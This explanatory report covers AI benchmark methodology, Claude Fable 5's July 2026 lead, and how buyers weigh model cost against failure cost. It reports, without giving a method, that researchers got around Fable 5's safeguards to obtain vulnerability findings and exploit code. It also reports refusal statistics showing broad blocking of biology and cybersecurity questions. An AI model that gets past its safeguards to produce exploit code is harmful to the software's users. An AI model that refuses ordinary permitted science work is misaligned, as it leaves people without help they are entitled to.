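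Models can search the web, run code and take up to 250 turns. A judge then receives the assignment, any reference files and two anonymous submissions, and decides which submission is better. Artificial Analysis first pairs models evenly across tasks, judges and opponents. Later it mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because those comparisons provide more information about how the models rank.

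In June 2026, version 2 of the test fixed human expert performance at 1000 on the Elo scale, so a model rated 1400 would be expected to win about 91% of comparisons with the experts' work. The rating measures professional ability only indirectly, because AI judges decide who wins, and they may be more easily impressed by length or polish than a client such as a concert venue, which would care most about whether the stage plan was correct.

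Version 2.1 dropped the human reference point and instead fixed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 currently leads with 1866, but because the scale is no longer tied to human experts, that rating doesn't mean it is 866 points above them. Its lead over Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) is small compared with the confidence intervals, which are about 26 points either way.

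Version 2 also replaced a single Gemini judge with a panel of three models from different laboratories, a reasonable response to the risk that one judge favors its own family's style. The assignments are still public, which is the other main problem. Laboratories can practice on them, and a model that searches the web during the test might find material about them. AA-Briefcase avoids these two risks by keeping its tasks private and giving models no web access.

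### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors, presents it as a response to older tests on which models already scored above 90%. Nearly 1,000 experts, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions. Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About a quarter of the exam's questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

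The organizers selected HLE questions partly by trying them on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing those models with others on HLE, because the selection may be biased against them. This doesn't affect a comparison between 2026 models. Filtering for difficulty can also increase the share of faulty questions, because when the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail and the question looks hard.

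To find such faults, Scale AI ran a program until March 2025 that paid people for reporting serious errors, and the organizers settled on the final 2,500 questions in April. They later started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep revising with feedback from outside experts. Scale Labs says researchers will be able to switch to it when leading models reach the original's "noise ceiling". Above this level, a higher score may reflect agreement with mistakes in the answer key more than extra ability, so small gaps between leading models are hardest to trust near the ceiling.

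HLE-Diamond is a cleaned and updated set of 1,000 questions. Models answer without tools and give an explanation and a confidence score, but only the answer affects the result. Unlike AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond does not penalize wrong guesses.

The revision also put models that can't accept images at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis used to run only the 2,158 HLE questions without images, but 272 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions include an image. A model that can't accept images receives only the text of those questions and is still scored on all 1,000. In the worst case, it loses 27 points on the test and nearly 7 on the Economics Index, where HLE-Diamond has its largest weight. The index could therefore make a capable model look noticeably worse than it is for an economist who works only with text.

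Both versions are public, so cleaning the answer key doesn't stop models from learning the answers. The questions in the Diamond set are still academic and have short answers, so they only indirectly measure the legal argument or financial analysis that they stand for in the indices.

### Business software and long documents

AutomationBench-AA comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business apps. A model works in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira, and must find and use the right commands within 50 turns. The tasks cover finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support.

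Programs check the final state of the simulated apps, so scores don't depend on an AI judge's preferences in style. A hypothetical task might have the objective of entering a refund in a spreadsheet and the guardrail of leaving the other rows alone. A model that breaks a guardrail gets no credit. This rule is sensible for software that acts on real accounts, although it treats all guardrails alike. These checks are also better at confirming that a model sent an email than at judging whether the email was tactful. Artificial Analysis runs each private task only once, so the result doesn't show how reliably a model would repeat a success.

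GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, requires a model to answer questions about real professional documents. The 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages, or about 46 per task, and average nearly 13 criteria each. An answer fully passes only if it meets every criterion, so a model that met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would fully pass only about half of its attempts. Artificial Analysis also publishes the average share of criteria passed, which is a better guide for someone who plans to check and correct the answers.

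The judge for GDP.pdf is given the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. It can confirm that an answer contains the required points, but may miss a false statement that no criterion covers. The tasks are also public. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI prepare the documents differently and use different judges, so their scores aren't comparable.

AA-LCR, the company's older test of long documents, gives a model about 100,000 tokens of reports, legal documents, consultations and similar texts for each question. Answering usually requires combining information from several of them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis corrected the answer keys for 16 of the 100 questions. The general Intelligence Index had used the uncorrected version throughout the summer, when its leading models were only a point or two apart. The effect on any one comparison was probably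 modest, because AA-LCR had a small weight in the index and all models were graded against the same faulty keys.

MLCR-AA, which only the healthcare index uses, applies the same idea to medical records. Wisedocs based it on the work of people who review insurance and healthcare claims, who have to establish when symptoms began, what caused an injury, and which treatments relate to the claim. The records are synthetic but realistic, and each case has between 25,000 and 64,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis uses 60 private questions from the two hardest levels and asks each one three times.

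An answer passes when at least two of three AI judges find it both complete and accurate. The judges use the medical record as well as the experts' answer, and any claim that contradicts the record counts against the model. This guards against invented details better than the grading in GDP.pdf or AA-Briefcase does. The test's main weakness is its small number of questions, each worth 1.7 points. Its subject is also narrower than the name of the index suggests, because a claims reviewer reconstructs past care and doesn't decide how to treat a patient.

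### Research and programming

The remaining four tests count only toward the Engineering Index. CritPt contains 70 research-level physics problems, and a model can run calculations in Python before it submits a number, a formula or a short program. Only 40 affect the score. The company removed the other 30 because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts, so they no longer distinguished the best models.

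Physicists revised CritPt to fix errors, typos and problems that gave too little information. In November, Artificial Analysis regraded every model after CritPt's creators improved the grading software. These fixes make the scores more reliable, but CritPt is still a physics test, so it is less useful to an engineer who designs bridges or factory equipment than to a theoretical physicist.

In Terminal-Bench, a model completes technical jobs by typing commands into a computer terminal. The jobs include system setup, data processing, model training and security work. Tasks in an earlier edition included "cobol-modernization", "password-recovery" and "configure-git-webserver". A task counts as completed only if every automated check succeeds. The checks run in a separate environment so that a model can't pass by tampering with them.

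Grading programs can also make mistakes. In September, Artificial Analysis found that SciCode, a scientific programming test it has since dropped from the general index, had been failing some correct programs because they ran slowly, so it raised the time limit from one minute to five. Terminal-Bench's checks have also been updated. But its tasks are public, so a model may have seen them before, and better checks can't detect that.

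Terminal-Bench-Science uses the same format for research. Its tasks come from real scientific practice, and experts review each one. A model has up to 1,000 steps and three attempts at each task. The 0.1 release, which is also public, is small and uneven, with 19 tasks from the life sciences but only eight from the earth sciences.

FrontierCode, from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, sets a higher standard for programming. Each task requires a change to a real open-source project, written well enough that the project's maintainers would accept it. Programs test whether the code works, and an AI judge assesses it against a rubric that maintainers helped write. A model scores zero if it fails any essential check. Otherwise, it earns partial credit for the remaining criteria.

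The tasks are private but the projects are public, so a model might find the real solution online. The grading software scans the record of each attempt and gives no credit if the model looked the solution up. It can't detect whether the model learned the solution in training.

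## How far ahead was Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and what did its lead cost?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 came first in the six indices about a month later, and its customers couldn't use it for 19 of the days in between. Anthropic's system card, a report on the models' abilities and risks, describes them as "two configurations" of one new model (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of organizations that protect important software. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and it has filters that redirect some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 when the filters don't redirect a request.

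Both models cost $10 per million input tokens (the text a model receives) and $50 per million output tokens (the text it produces). That was twice the price of Opus 4.8 but less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from both new models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a commercial product. According to Anthropic's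 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities.

The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and access resumed the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Artificial Analysis had tested Fable 5 before its June launch. If the July indices reused those results, they measure a slightly less restricted product than the one on sale in July.

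Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after July 7 and charge for it through usage credits. After complaints, it extended subscribers' access to July 12, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). It then included the model permanently in its more expensive plans from July 20. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison attributed the reversal mainly to competition from OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis bases its reported costs on token prices, so they don't reflect what a subscriber paid.

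Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic says it uses this data only for safety, not for training. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on those terms. A law firm or hospital with confidential files might have the same objection, regardless of the model's score.

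### When Opus 4.8 answered instead

Fable 5's filters were separate AI systems called classifiers. They looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs of distillation, the practice of collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests automatically. Developers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had turned this fallback on.

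Artificial Analysis turned it on and counted Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score. The July entry, "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)", is therefore a blend of two models. How much Opus 4.8 contributed depended on the subject:

| Where the fallback occurred | How often |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, according to Anthropic | Under 5% of sessions |
| Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
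| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
| AA-Omniscience | 9% of questions |
| GDPval-AA (office assignments) | 2% of tasks |

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most of the fallbacks in its general index came from scientific questions. *Claude Fable 5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports few fallbacks on office assignments, which suggests that the filters had little effect on the work that counts most in the finance and strategy scores.

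The way testers handled flagged requests could change the results considerably. Vals AI, another benchmarking company, published one set of scores with the fallback and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score was nearly the same in both, at 75.1% and 74.9%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93% to 56% and its rank from 2nd to 94th. Vals reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

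Fable 5's lead in Artificial Analysis's indices did not extend to every test of long tasks. On one such test, Agents' Last Exam, the filters affected about 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the two models combined passed 22.0% overall, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

### What the fallback means for the healthcare score

Of the six indices, the healthcare index is the most exposed to Fable 5's biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". An update on August 7 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic expected the update to help with interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms, and clinical tasks for health professionals. One sample workflow in Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* is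 reassessing a patient with worsening symptoms using new lab results and imaging. In July, a request like that could easily have fallen back to Opus 4.8.

Artificial Analysis gives no fallback rate for health questions alone, so this estimate is an inference. AA-Omniscience then had 6,000 questions in six domains, so a 9% fallback rate means Opus 4.8 answered about 540 of them. If the domains were of similar size and all 540 were health questions, Opus 4.8 would have answered 54% of the health questions. The real share must have been lower, because questions on biology, chemistry and computer security also appear in other domains.

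Suppose Opus 4.8 answered a third of the health questions, and Fable 5 would have been ten percentage points more accurate on them. Overall accuracy on the health questions would then be 3.3 points lower than if Fable 5 had answered them all. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, whose weights predate November's, gives health knowledge 30% of the healthcare index, so the index would be about one point lower. On this reasoning, the July score slightly understates Fable 5's own capability.

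The score was too high for a hospital that connected to Fable 5 without the fallback, because a third of the health questions would have produced no answer. If the blend's accuracy was 60%, this hospital would have seen about 40%, and that component alone would have lowered the index by six points. After the August update, the score was out of date and too low, because Fable 5 began to answer many more health questions itself.

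Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions in both its own entry and Fable 5's, so the two entries' scores on those questions can differ only by chance. Any real lead Fable 5 had over Opus 4.8 in healthcare must have come from the questions it answered itself.

### The July standings

Opus 4.8 at maximum effort was second to Fable 5 in at least four of the six industry indices. The Decoder counted six second places for it, of which at most two can have been in coding and agentic work. GPT-5.5 was second wherever Opus 4.8 wasn't. Below second place, the order of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 varied by field.

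GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in five of the six indices. It came closest to the leading proprietary models in Engineering, where it was fifth overall with 53 points. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both had 55, and the two-point gap may be partly noise.

Strategy & Ops was the exception. The best open-weight model there, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 38 points, 12 behind Fable 5's score of about 50. The field therefore mattered in July for a company that wanted to run a model on its own machines.

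At launch, Fable 5 had the highest score on only five of the ten tests in the Intelligence Index, as it stood before the June 16 revision. But it was strongest on tests that carry a lot of weight in the industry scores:

- On GDPval-AA version 2, it had an Elo rating of 1818 in mid-June, compared with 1638 for Opus 4.8 and 1531 for GPT-5.5. A gap of 180 points means winning about 74% of comparisons.
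- On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8.
- On AA-Omniscience its net score was 40, seven points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The gain came mainly from more correct answers, not from fewer invented ones.

Claude Fable 5 also led AA-Briefcase by a wide margin in June. In the earlier weights, these office tests, together with Humanity's Last Exam and factual accuracy, make up 95% of the Economics Index, 80% of Finance & Accounting, 75% of Legal, 65% of both Healthcare & Medical and Strategy & Ops, and at least 55% of Engineering. The July weights may have differed somewhat, but with leads this large, Claude Fable 5 was likely to top every index under almost any similar weights.

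The size of the lead is harder to judge. Fable 5 was 3.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index at launch. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put the gain at 5.7%. After the June revision, the gap was four points. Ethan Mollick, an economist who writes about language models, argued that benchmarks couldn't yet capture how much better Fable 5 was, but The Decoder saw no evidence for this. Benchmarks hide progress when the best models are close to a perfect score, but Fable 5 had only about half of the available points in Strategy & Ops, so that can't be the explanation there.

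### How the bill for one task adds up

Developers charge for four kinds of tokens, and The Decoder listed Fable 5's price for each:

| Kind of token | Price per million |
|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $10 |
| Input written to a cache for five minutes | $12.50 |
| Input read from the cache | $1 |
| Output | $50 |

The cache matters because a language model keeps no memory between requests. In an agentic task, the program sends the model everything so far (instructions, files, earlier steps and their results) each time it requests another step. Caching lets the developer reuse its earlier processing of the repeated part and charge much less for it.

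The cost of one task is then:

cost = (10*u* + 12.5*w* + 1*r* + 50*o*) / 1,000,000

Here *u* is the number of ordinary input tokens, *w* the number written to the cache, *r* the number read from it, and *o* the number of output tokens.

Take an invented task that begins with 20,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each turn the model writes 1,000 tokens and a tool returns another 1,000, so the next request is 2,000 tokens longer. At Fable 5's prices, the bill depends on the number of turns like this:

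| | 10 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written to the cache | 38,000 | 118,000 |
| Tokens read from the cache | 252,000 | 3,332,000 |
| Output tokens | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| **Cost with caching** | **$1.23** | **$7.31** |
| **Cost without caching** | **$3.40** | **$37.00** |

Without a cache, taking five times as many turns costs about eleven times as much, because the model reprocesses the growing history at every turn. With caching, it costs about six times as much.

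Reasoning adds to the output. If the model wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each of the 50 steps, it would add $7.50 and double the cached bill, even if the program dropped the reasoning from later requests. Reasoning can be expensive on short questions too. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 running Humanity's Last Exam with Fable 5, more than for any other model it had tested. That is about a dollar for each of the 2,158 questions the company then used. At $50 per million, a dollar buys 20,000 output tokens, while the answer may be a single number.

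Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task for its Intelligence Index by dividing the total cost of a model's run by the number of tasks. The industry indices also have a cost per task, presumably calculated the same way from their own component tests. This figure averages very different kinds of work. For example, 900 short questions at 10 cents each and 100 long projects at $30 each average $3.09 per task.

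The total also differs slightly from what Artificial Analysis itself paid. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company combines the token counts that the developer reports with live measurements of how often the model's customers typically benefit from the cache. This should come closer to a normal customer's costs than one test run would, but customers whose requests have little in common will pay more.

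### Why the list price is a poor guide

Each of Fable 5's token prices was twice that of Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 would have cost twice as much per task if both models had used the same number of each type of token. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), from July 17, reports costs per task on the Intelligence Index of $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, a ratio of about 1.5. Fallback explains little of the difference. Even if 8% of Fable 5's tasks had cost no more than they did with Opus 4.8, the ratio would have been about 1.9. Fable 5 must have used fewer tokens or a larger share of cheaper cached tokens.

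A month earlier, the same comparison had given $3.25 and $1.78. Neither model's list price had changed, and Artificial Analysis doesn't explain why Fable 5's figure fell by 50 cents. It may have had better data on caching once customers could use the model again. A cost per task can move by 15% in a month, so small differences in cost deserve as much caution as small differences in score.

The choice of tasks can have a much larger effect. On CursorBench, a coding test from the maker of the programming tool Cursor, Fable 5 cost $17.32 per task at maximum effort, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. That is more than six times its July cost on the Intelligence Index. It cost even more on AA-Briefcase, at over $31. Its successor, Fable 5.1, has the same list price and cost $3.76 per task at its highest effort setting in September. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives $10.85 for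 a later version of the index, which has more long tasks.

So a buyer can't work out a budget from the price list or an index alone. The most reliable method is to run a few dozen typical tasks and look at the bill.

### What the lead cost in Strategy & Ops

In the Strategy & Ops Index, Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03, so Fable 5 was about 116 times as expensive. Because the $0.03 figure is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 99 to 139.

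The extra $3.45 per task bought 12 more points, or about $0.29 per point. Rounding in the scores makes this uncertain too, with a plausible range of $0.27 to $0.31. It is also an average across the whole gap, and the points near the top usually cost more than those near the bottom. The company's general index, which has prices for more models, shows this better:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Extra cost per point, compared with the row above |
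|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 44 | $0.04 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 51 | $0.32 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | $0.99 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 60 | $2.75 | $0.35 |

The scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek's cost, are from mid-June. The other figures are from July 17. Opus 4.8 doesn't fit the pattern, because it scored only one point higher than GPT-5.5 but cost $0.81 more per task. A buyer who wanted to improve on GPT-5.5 got better value from Fable 5, at $0.35 for each point gained, than from Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 was cheaper overall.

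GLM-5.2, which scored 53 points in engineering, cost between $0.26 and $0.58 per task across the six industry indices. The top of that range is a sixth of what Fable 5 cost in Strategy & Ops. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model with mid-range scores, cost less than $0.04 per task in all six.

These ratios compare prices but don't measure value, since a point isn't a fixed amount of useful work. Whether 12 points are worth $3.45 depends on how serious a mistake would be for the buyer. The comparison also became dated within days, as cheaper rivals to Fable 5 appeared.

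### How far Arena's users agreed

Fable 5 also led the July 7 rankings from Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers to their own requests. In Agent Arena it was 16.6% above the average model, compared with 8.7% for GPT-5.5 and 6.6% for GLM-5.2.

Fable 5's lead on Arena is useful evidence because Arena uses different questions from the industry indices, human voters instead of AI judges, and no weights taken from job descriptions. If Fable 5's first places on the indices had come only from a lucky choice of tests or a grader biased toward Claude's style, it probably would not have led Arena too. The agent ranking also has the same three models in the same order as the Intelligence Index.

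Lower down, the rankings agreed less. Google's best model was seventh in Arena's text ranking and OpenAI's was tenth, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the top few models on Artificial Analysis's general index and second on two of its eight specialized ones. DeepSeek's best model was 38th in the text ranking, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro beat every other open-weight model in Strategy & Ops. People who chat with a model may care about tone and clarity, while an office benchmark rewards finding the right figure in a spreadsheet. A company that used Arena's text ranking to find the second-best model for office work could have missed GPT-5.5.

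Arena also can't confirm the size of Fable 5's lead, because a percentage above the average model isn't comparable with index points. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about ten days by July 7, so it had probably collected fewer votes than older models. Voters also don't see what each answer costs, so a model that costs a hundred times as much can win with a slightly better answer.

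## When is the more expensive model worth its price?

In July, Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro in Strategy & Ops and cost $3.45 more per task. A buyer can't choose between the two models on those numbers alone, because 12 index points don't mean 12 more successful jobs out of 100. The value of a success also varies. A misfiled support ticket may take a colleague a minute to fix, while a wrong figure in a bid can lose a contract.

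### What a failure costs

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, convert everything that matters about a model into dollars. That includes the price of error, the amount a buyer would pay to avoid one mistake. In simplified form:

expected cost of a task = model's bill + cost of waiting + failure rate × cost of a failure

If two models take equally long, the dearer one pays when:

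gain in success rate × cost of a failure > difference in price

Suppose Fable 5 would succeed on 12 more tasks out of 100 than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Dividing $3.45 by 0.12 gives $28.75, so Fable 5 is worth its price if a failure costs more than that. The 12% is an assumption made for this example. It isn't the 12-point index gap, and the true gain on a particular company's work could be larger, smaller or even negative. The answer depends heavily on it:

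| Assumed gain in success rate | A failure must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | $115.00 |
| 12 percentage points | $28.75 |
| 30 percentage points | $11.50 |

At $60 an hour, $28.75 pays for about 29 minutes of an employee's work. Under the 12% assumption, if someone reviews every result, DeepSeek is the better choice when a bad result takes five minutes to repair, and Fable 5 is better when it takes an hour.

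Failures that nobody catches can cost far more. Zellinger and Thomson use malpractice lawsuits to estimate the cost of an error in medical diagnosis. They multiply a typical payout of about $500,000 by the roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, and get $333. At that cost per error, Fable 5 would need a gain of only about one percentage point to be worth its higher price. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the harm to the patient.

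Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available, because mistakes cost much more than computing. But the models they tested cost up to about ten cents per question, and at that price the advice covered nearly all office work. At $3.48 per task, it covers less of that work, though it still holds where mistakes are expensive.

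Besides DeepSeek, a buyer could choose GPT-5.5, which scored five points below Fable 5 on the general index and cost $1.76 less per task. If those five points corresponded to five more successes per 100 tasks, Fable 5 would be worth the extra money only when a failure costs more than $35.20. The best cheaper model is the right one to compare against, because comparing with the weakest overstates the value of the expensive model.

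Waiting for a model can cost more than using it. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the general index. If a $60-an-hour employee sat idle for those 45 minutes, the wait would add $45. O'Shei recommends the model for work that can run overnight, such as checking software or analyzing legal documents, where the delay costs very little.

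### Do benchmarks understate Fable 5?

If Ethan Mollick is right that current benchmarks can't measure Fable 5's full lead, its gain in success rate is larger than the scores show, and mistakes don't have to cost as much for the model to be worth its price.

*What it feels like to work with Mythos* (One Useful Thing) describes what Fable 5 made for Mollick, who had early access. For an interactive map of travel times, the model launched other AI agents, which retrieved more than 2,200 flights, along with rail schedules and road speeds. Mollick wrote that no earlier model had done even a halfway useful job of the map. In another project, Fable 5 wrote a 19-page design for research software, then spent nine and a half hours building it. Mollick found some errors and omissions in the software, and had spent only an hour with the results.

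These examples are impressive, but they don't show how often Fable 5 succeeds at such jobs or how much better it does than a cheaper model with the same instructions. They don't really answer The Decoder's objection that Mollick's claim lacked evidence.

Anthropic claimed at launch that Fable 5's lead grows as tasks get longer and more complex. This is plausible, and if so, an average over short and long tasks understates the gain on long tasks and overstates it on short ones. But the evidence is mixed, since Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 on the long tasks of Agents' Last Exam.

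Some users pay a lot for a model based on their own judgment of it. The company behind the online game Spawn spends over $3 million a month, 30 times its payroll, on tokens for agents that run on Fable models (Willison, 2026). Its developer says that Fable 5 made this way of working possible and that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 isn't quite good enough. Willison had trouble imagining the same approach for software where mistakes matter more.

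Buyers can measure the gain more reliably by running both models on their own tasks, as Anthropic's *Building on the Claude Platform* teaches developers to do before they move work to Fable 5. At the July prices, running 100 tasks on both models would cost about $350 in total, and grading the results may well cost more.

Even a test of 100 tasks leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose Fable 5 alone succeeds on 16 tasks, DeepSeek alone succeeds on 4, and both succeed or both fail on the other 80. The measured gain is 12 percentage points, give or take about 8, so the break-even cost of a failure could be anywhere from about $17 to $86. That range is still narrow enough to favor DeepSeek when a failure takes one minute to correct, and Fable 5 when a failure loses a contract.

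### Trying the cheap model first

A buyer doesn't have to use one model for everything. In a cascade, the cheap model attempts each task, something or someone checks the result, and only the failures go to the expensive model. The buyer always pays for the cheap attempt and the check, but saves an expensive call each time the cheap model succeeds. The cascade therefore pays when:

cheap call + checking < cheap model's success rate × expensive call

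If the calls cost $0.03 and $3.48 and the success rate is 50%, the right side is $1.74, so checking must cost less than $1.71 per task. That pays for 1 minute and 43 seconds of a $60-an-hour employee's time. Few people can check a financial model that quickly, but a program can run a test suite or compare totals for almost nothing.

If the company would have people review Fable 5's work anyway, only the second review of escalated tasks is an extra expense. In the same example, this doubles the limit on the cost of a review to $3.42.

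The rule also assumes that the check finds every failure. Suppose it misses one in ten failures, and that Fable 5 would succeed on 62 of 100 tasks, including all 50 that DeepSeek gets right. The check then misses five bad results, about 1.2 of which Fable 5 would have prevented. Even with a free check, the cascade saves about $188 per 100 tasks, so it isn't worth using if a failure costs more than about $157. False alarms are less serious, because a good result that fails the check only leads to an unnecessary call to Fable 5.

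Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. A first model answered each question and estimated its own chance of being right. If the estimate fell below a cutoff, the question went to a stronger model, Qwen3 235B. The researchers set the cutoff on 250 questions and measured the results on another 250. When they ignored delay, going straight to Qwen3 was generally better than using a cascade once a mistake cost more than ten cents.

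The exception was the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, with mistakes priced as high as $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B answered fewer questions correctly than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but was much better at detecting its own mistakes. It also graded all the models' answers in the experiment, which may have helped it a little. In a cascade, then, how easily the first model's mistakes can be detected can matter more than how many it makes.

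### Splitting the work between models

A router chooses a model before the work starts, which avoids paying for two attempts. The usual rule, given in *SWE-Router* (2026), is to estimate each model's chance of success on the task, subtract a penalty for its cost, and choose the model with the higher result. This applies the first decision rule to each task separately. If a failure costs $28.75, each extra dollar spent has to raise the chance of success by about 3.5 percentage points. That chance is hard to estimate beforehand because a short bug report may not show whether the fix takes one line or a week, and often this becomes clear only after the first few steps.

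Savings from routing vary a lot. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reviews the results of RouteLLM, a router that chose between GPT-4 and a weaker model. On MT Bench, a conversation test, the router cut costs by a factor of 3.66 and kept about 95% of GPT-4's score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it cut costs by a factor of only 1.49 and kept 87% of the score. These figures come from a setting that recovers just half of the quality gap between the two models. The operator also has to reset the router's cutoff whenever prices change.

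Two models can also share a task. Anthropic recommends two such arrangements for Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. In one, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 does the work and gets advice from Fable 5 about once per task. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, this gave 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of its cost. In the other, Fable 5 plans the work and assigns it to several copies of Sonnet 5. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, this gave 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of its cost.

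Whether the 8% or 4% loss matters again depends on the cost of a failure. If Fable 5 alone succeeded on 60% of tasks at $3.48 each, the adviser arrangement would lose 4.8 percentage points and save $1.29 per task, which is worthwhile if a failure costs less than about $27. The planner arrangement would lose 2.4 points and save $1.88 per task, which is worthwhile if a failure costs less than about $78. Anthropic, which sells both models, reported only one benchmark for each arrangement, so the numbers will probably differ on other work.

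*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) found no loss with a similar division of labor. The large model, GPT-6.1 Sol, planned each task and wrote the final answer. A small model, Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a single workstation, searched files, ran tests, read documents and sent back short reports. This saves money because the large model doesn't have to reread all the material at every step.

| Test | Tasks | Solved by GPT-6.1 Sol alone | Solved with the small model's help | Large model's cost, compared with working alone |
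|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 50 | 46 | 46 | 44% |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 75 | 63 | 63 | 37% |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 50 | 29 | 29 | 33% |
| Search questions | 694 | 663 | 663 | 41% |

The search result is the most convincing, because 50 programming tasks are too few to rule out a modest loss. Paying a provider to run the small model would raise the total on DeepSWE only from 33% to 38%. But the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and delegation cost more than it saved on 11% of the shorter programming tasks.

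About three-fifths of the saving on DeepSWE came from a short instruction that told the large model what to delegate and to take few steps itself. The instruction mattered even more with a tiny model of 2 billion parameters. The pair solved 30 of the 50 tasks when Gu and Lin included it, but only 22 when they left it out.

Delegating work poorly can cost more than not delegating it. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a strong model gave programming work to a small local model and checked the results. In one arrangement, the strong model's bill per verified success was about 8.6 times what it would have been if it had done the work itself. In a smaller trial, the local model's code passed, but delegation raised the bill from about 13 cents to 19 and the time from 27 seconds to 126. The small model wrote the code in these tests, whereas in Delegent it mostly did the searching and testing. *SwarmBench*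 (2026) likewise found that weak models in the directing role often caused redundant work, so using a cheaper director can raise the total bill.

Changing the software around a model is sometimes easier than changing the model. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compared six models in two versions of such software, and the leaner version cut each model's cost by 33% to 61%. Switching from the most expensive model to the cheapest saved 36%. But those models cost between $0.16 and $0.25 per task, so the comparison is little help in choosing between models that cost $3.48 and $0.03.

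Lowering the reasoning effort is even simpler. In September, Fable 5.1's highest setting cost $1.04 more per task than the next one down and scored one point higher on the general index. If that point meant one more success per 100 tasks, the highest setting would be worth its price only if a failure cost more than $104.

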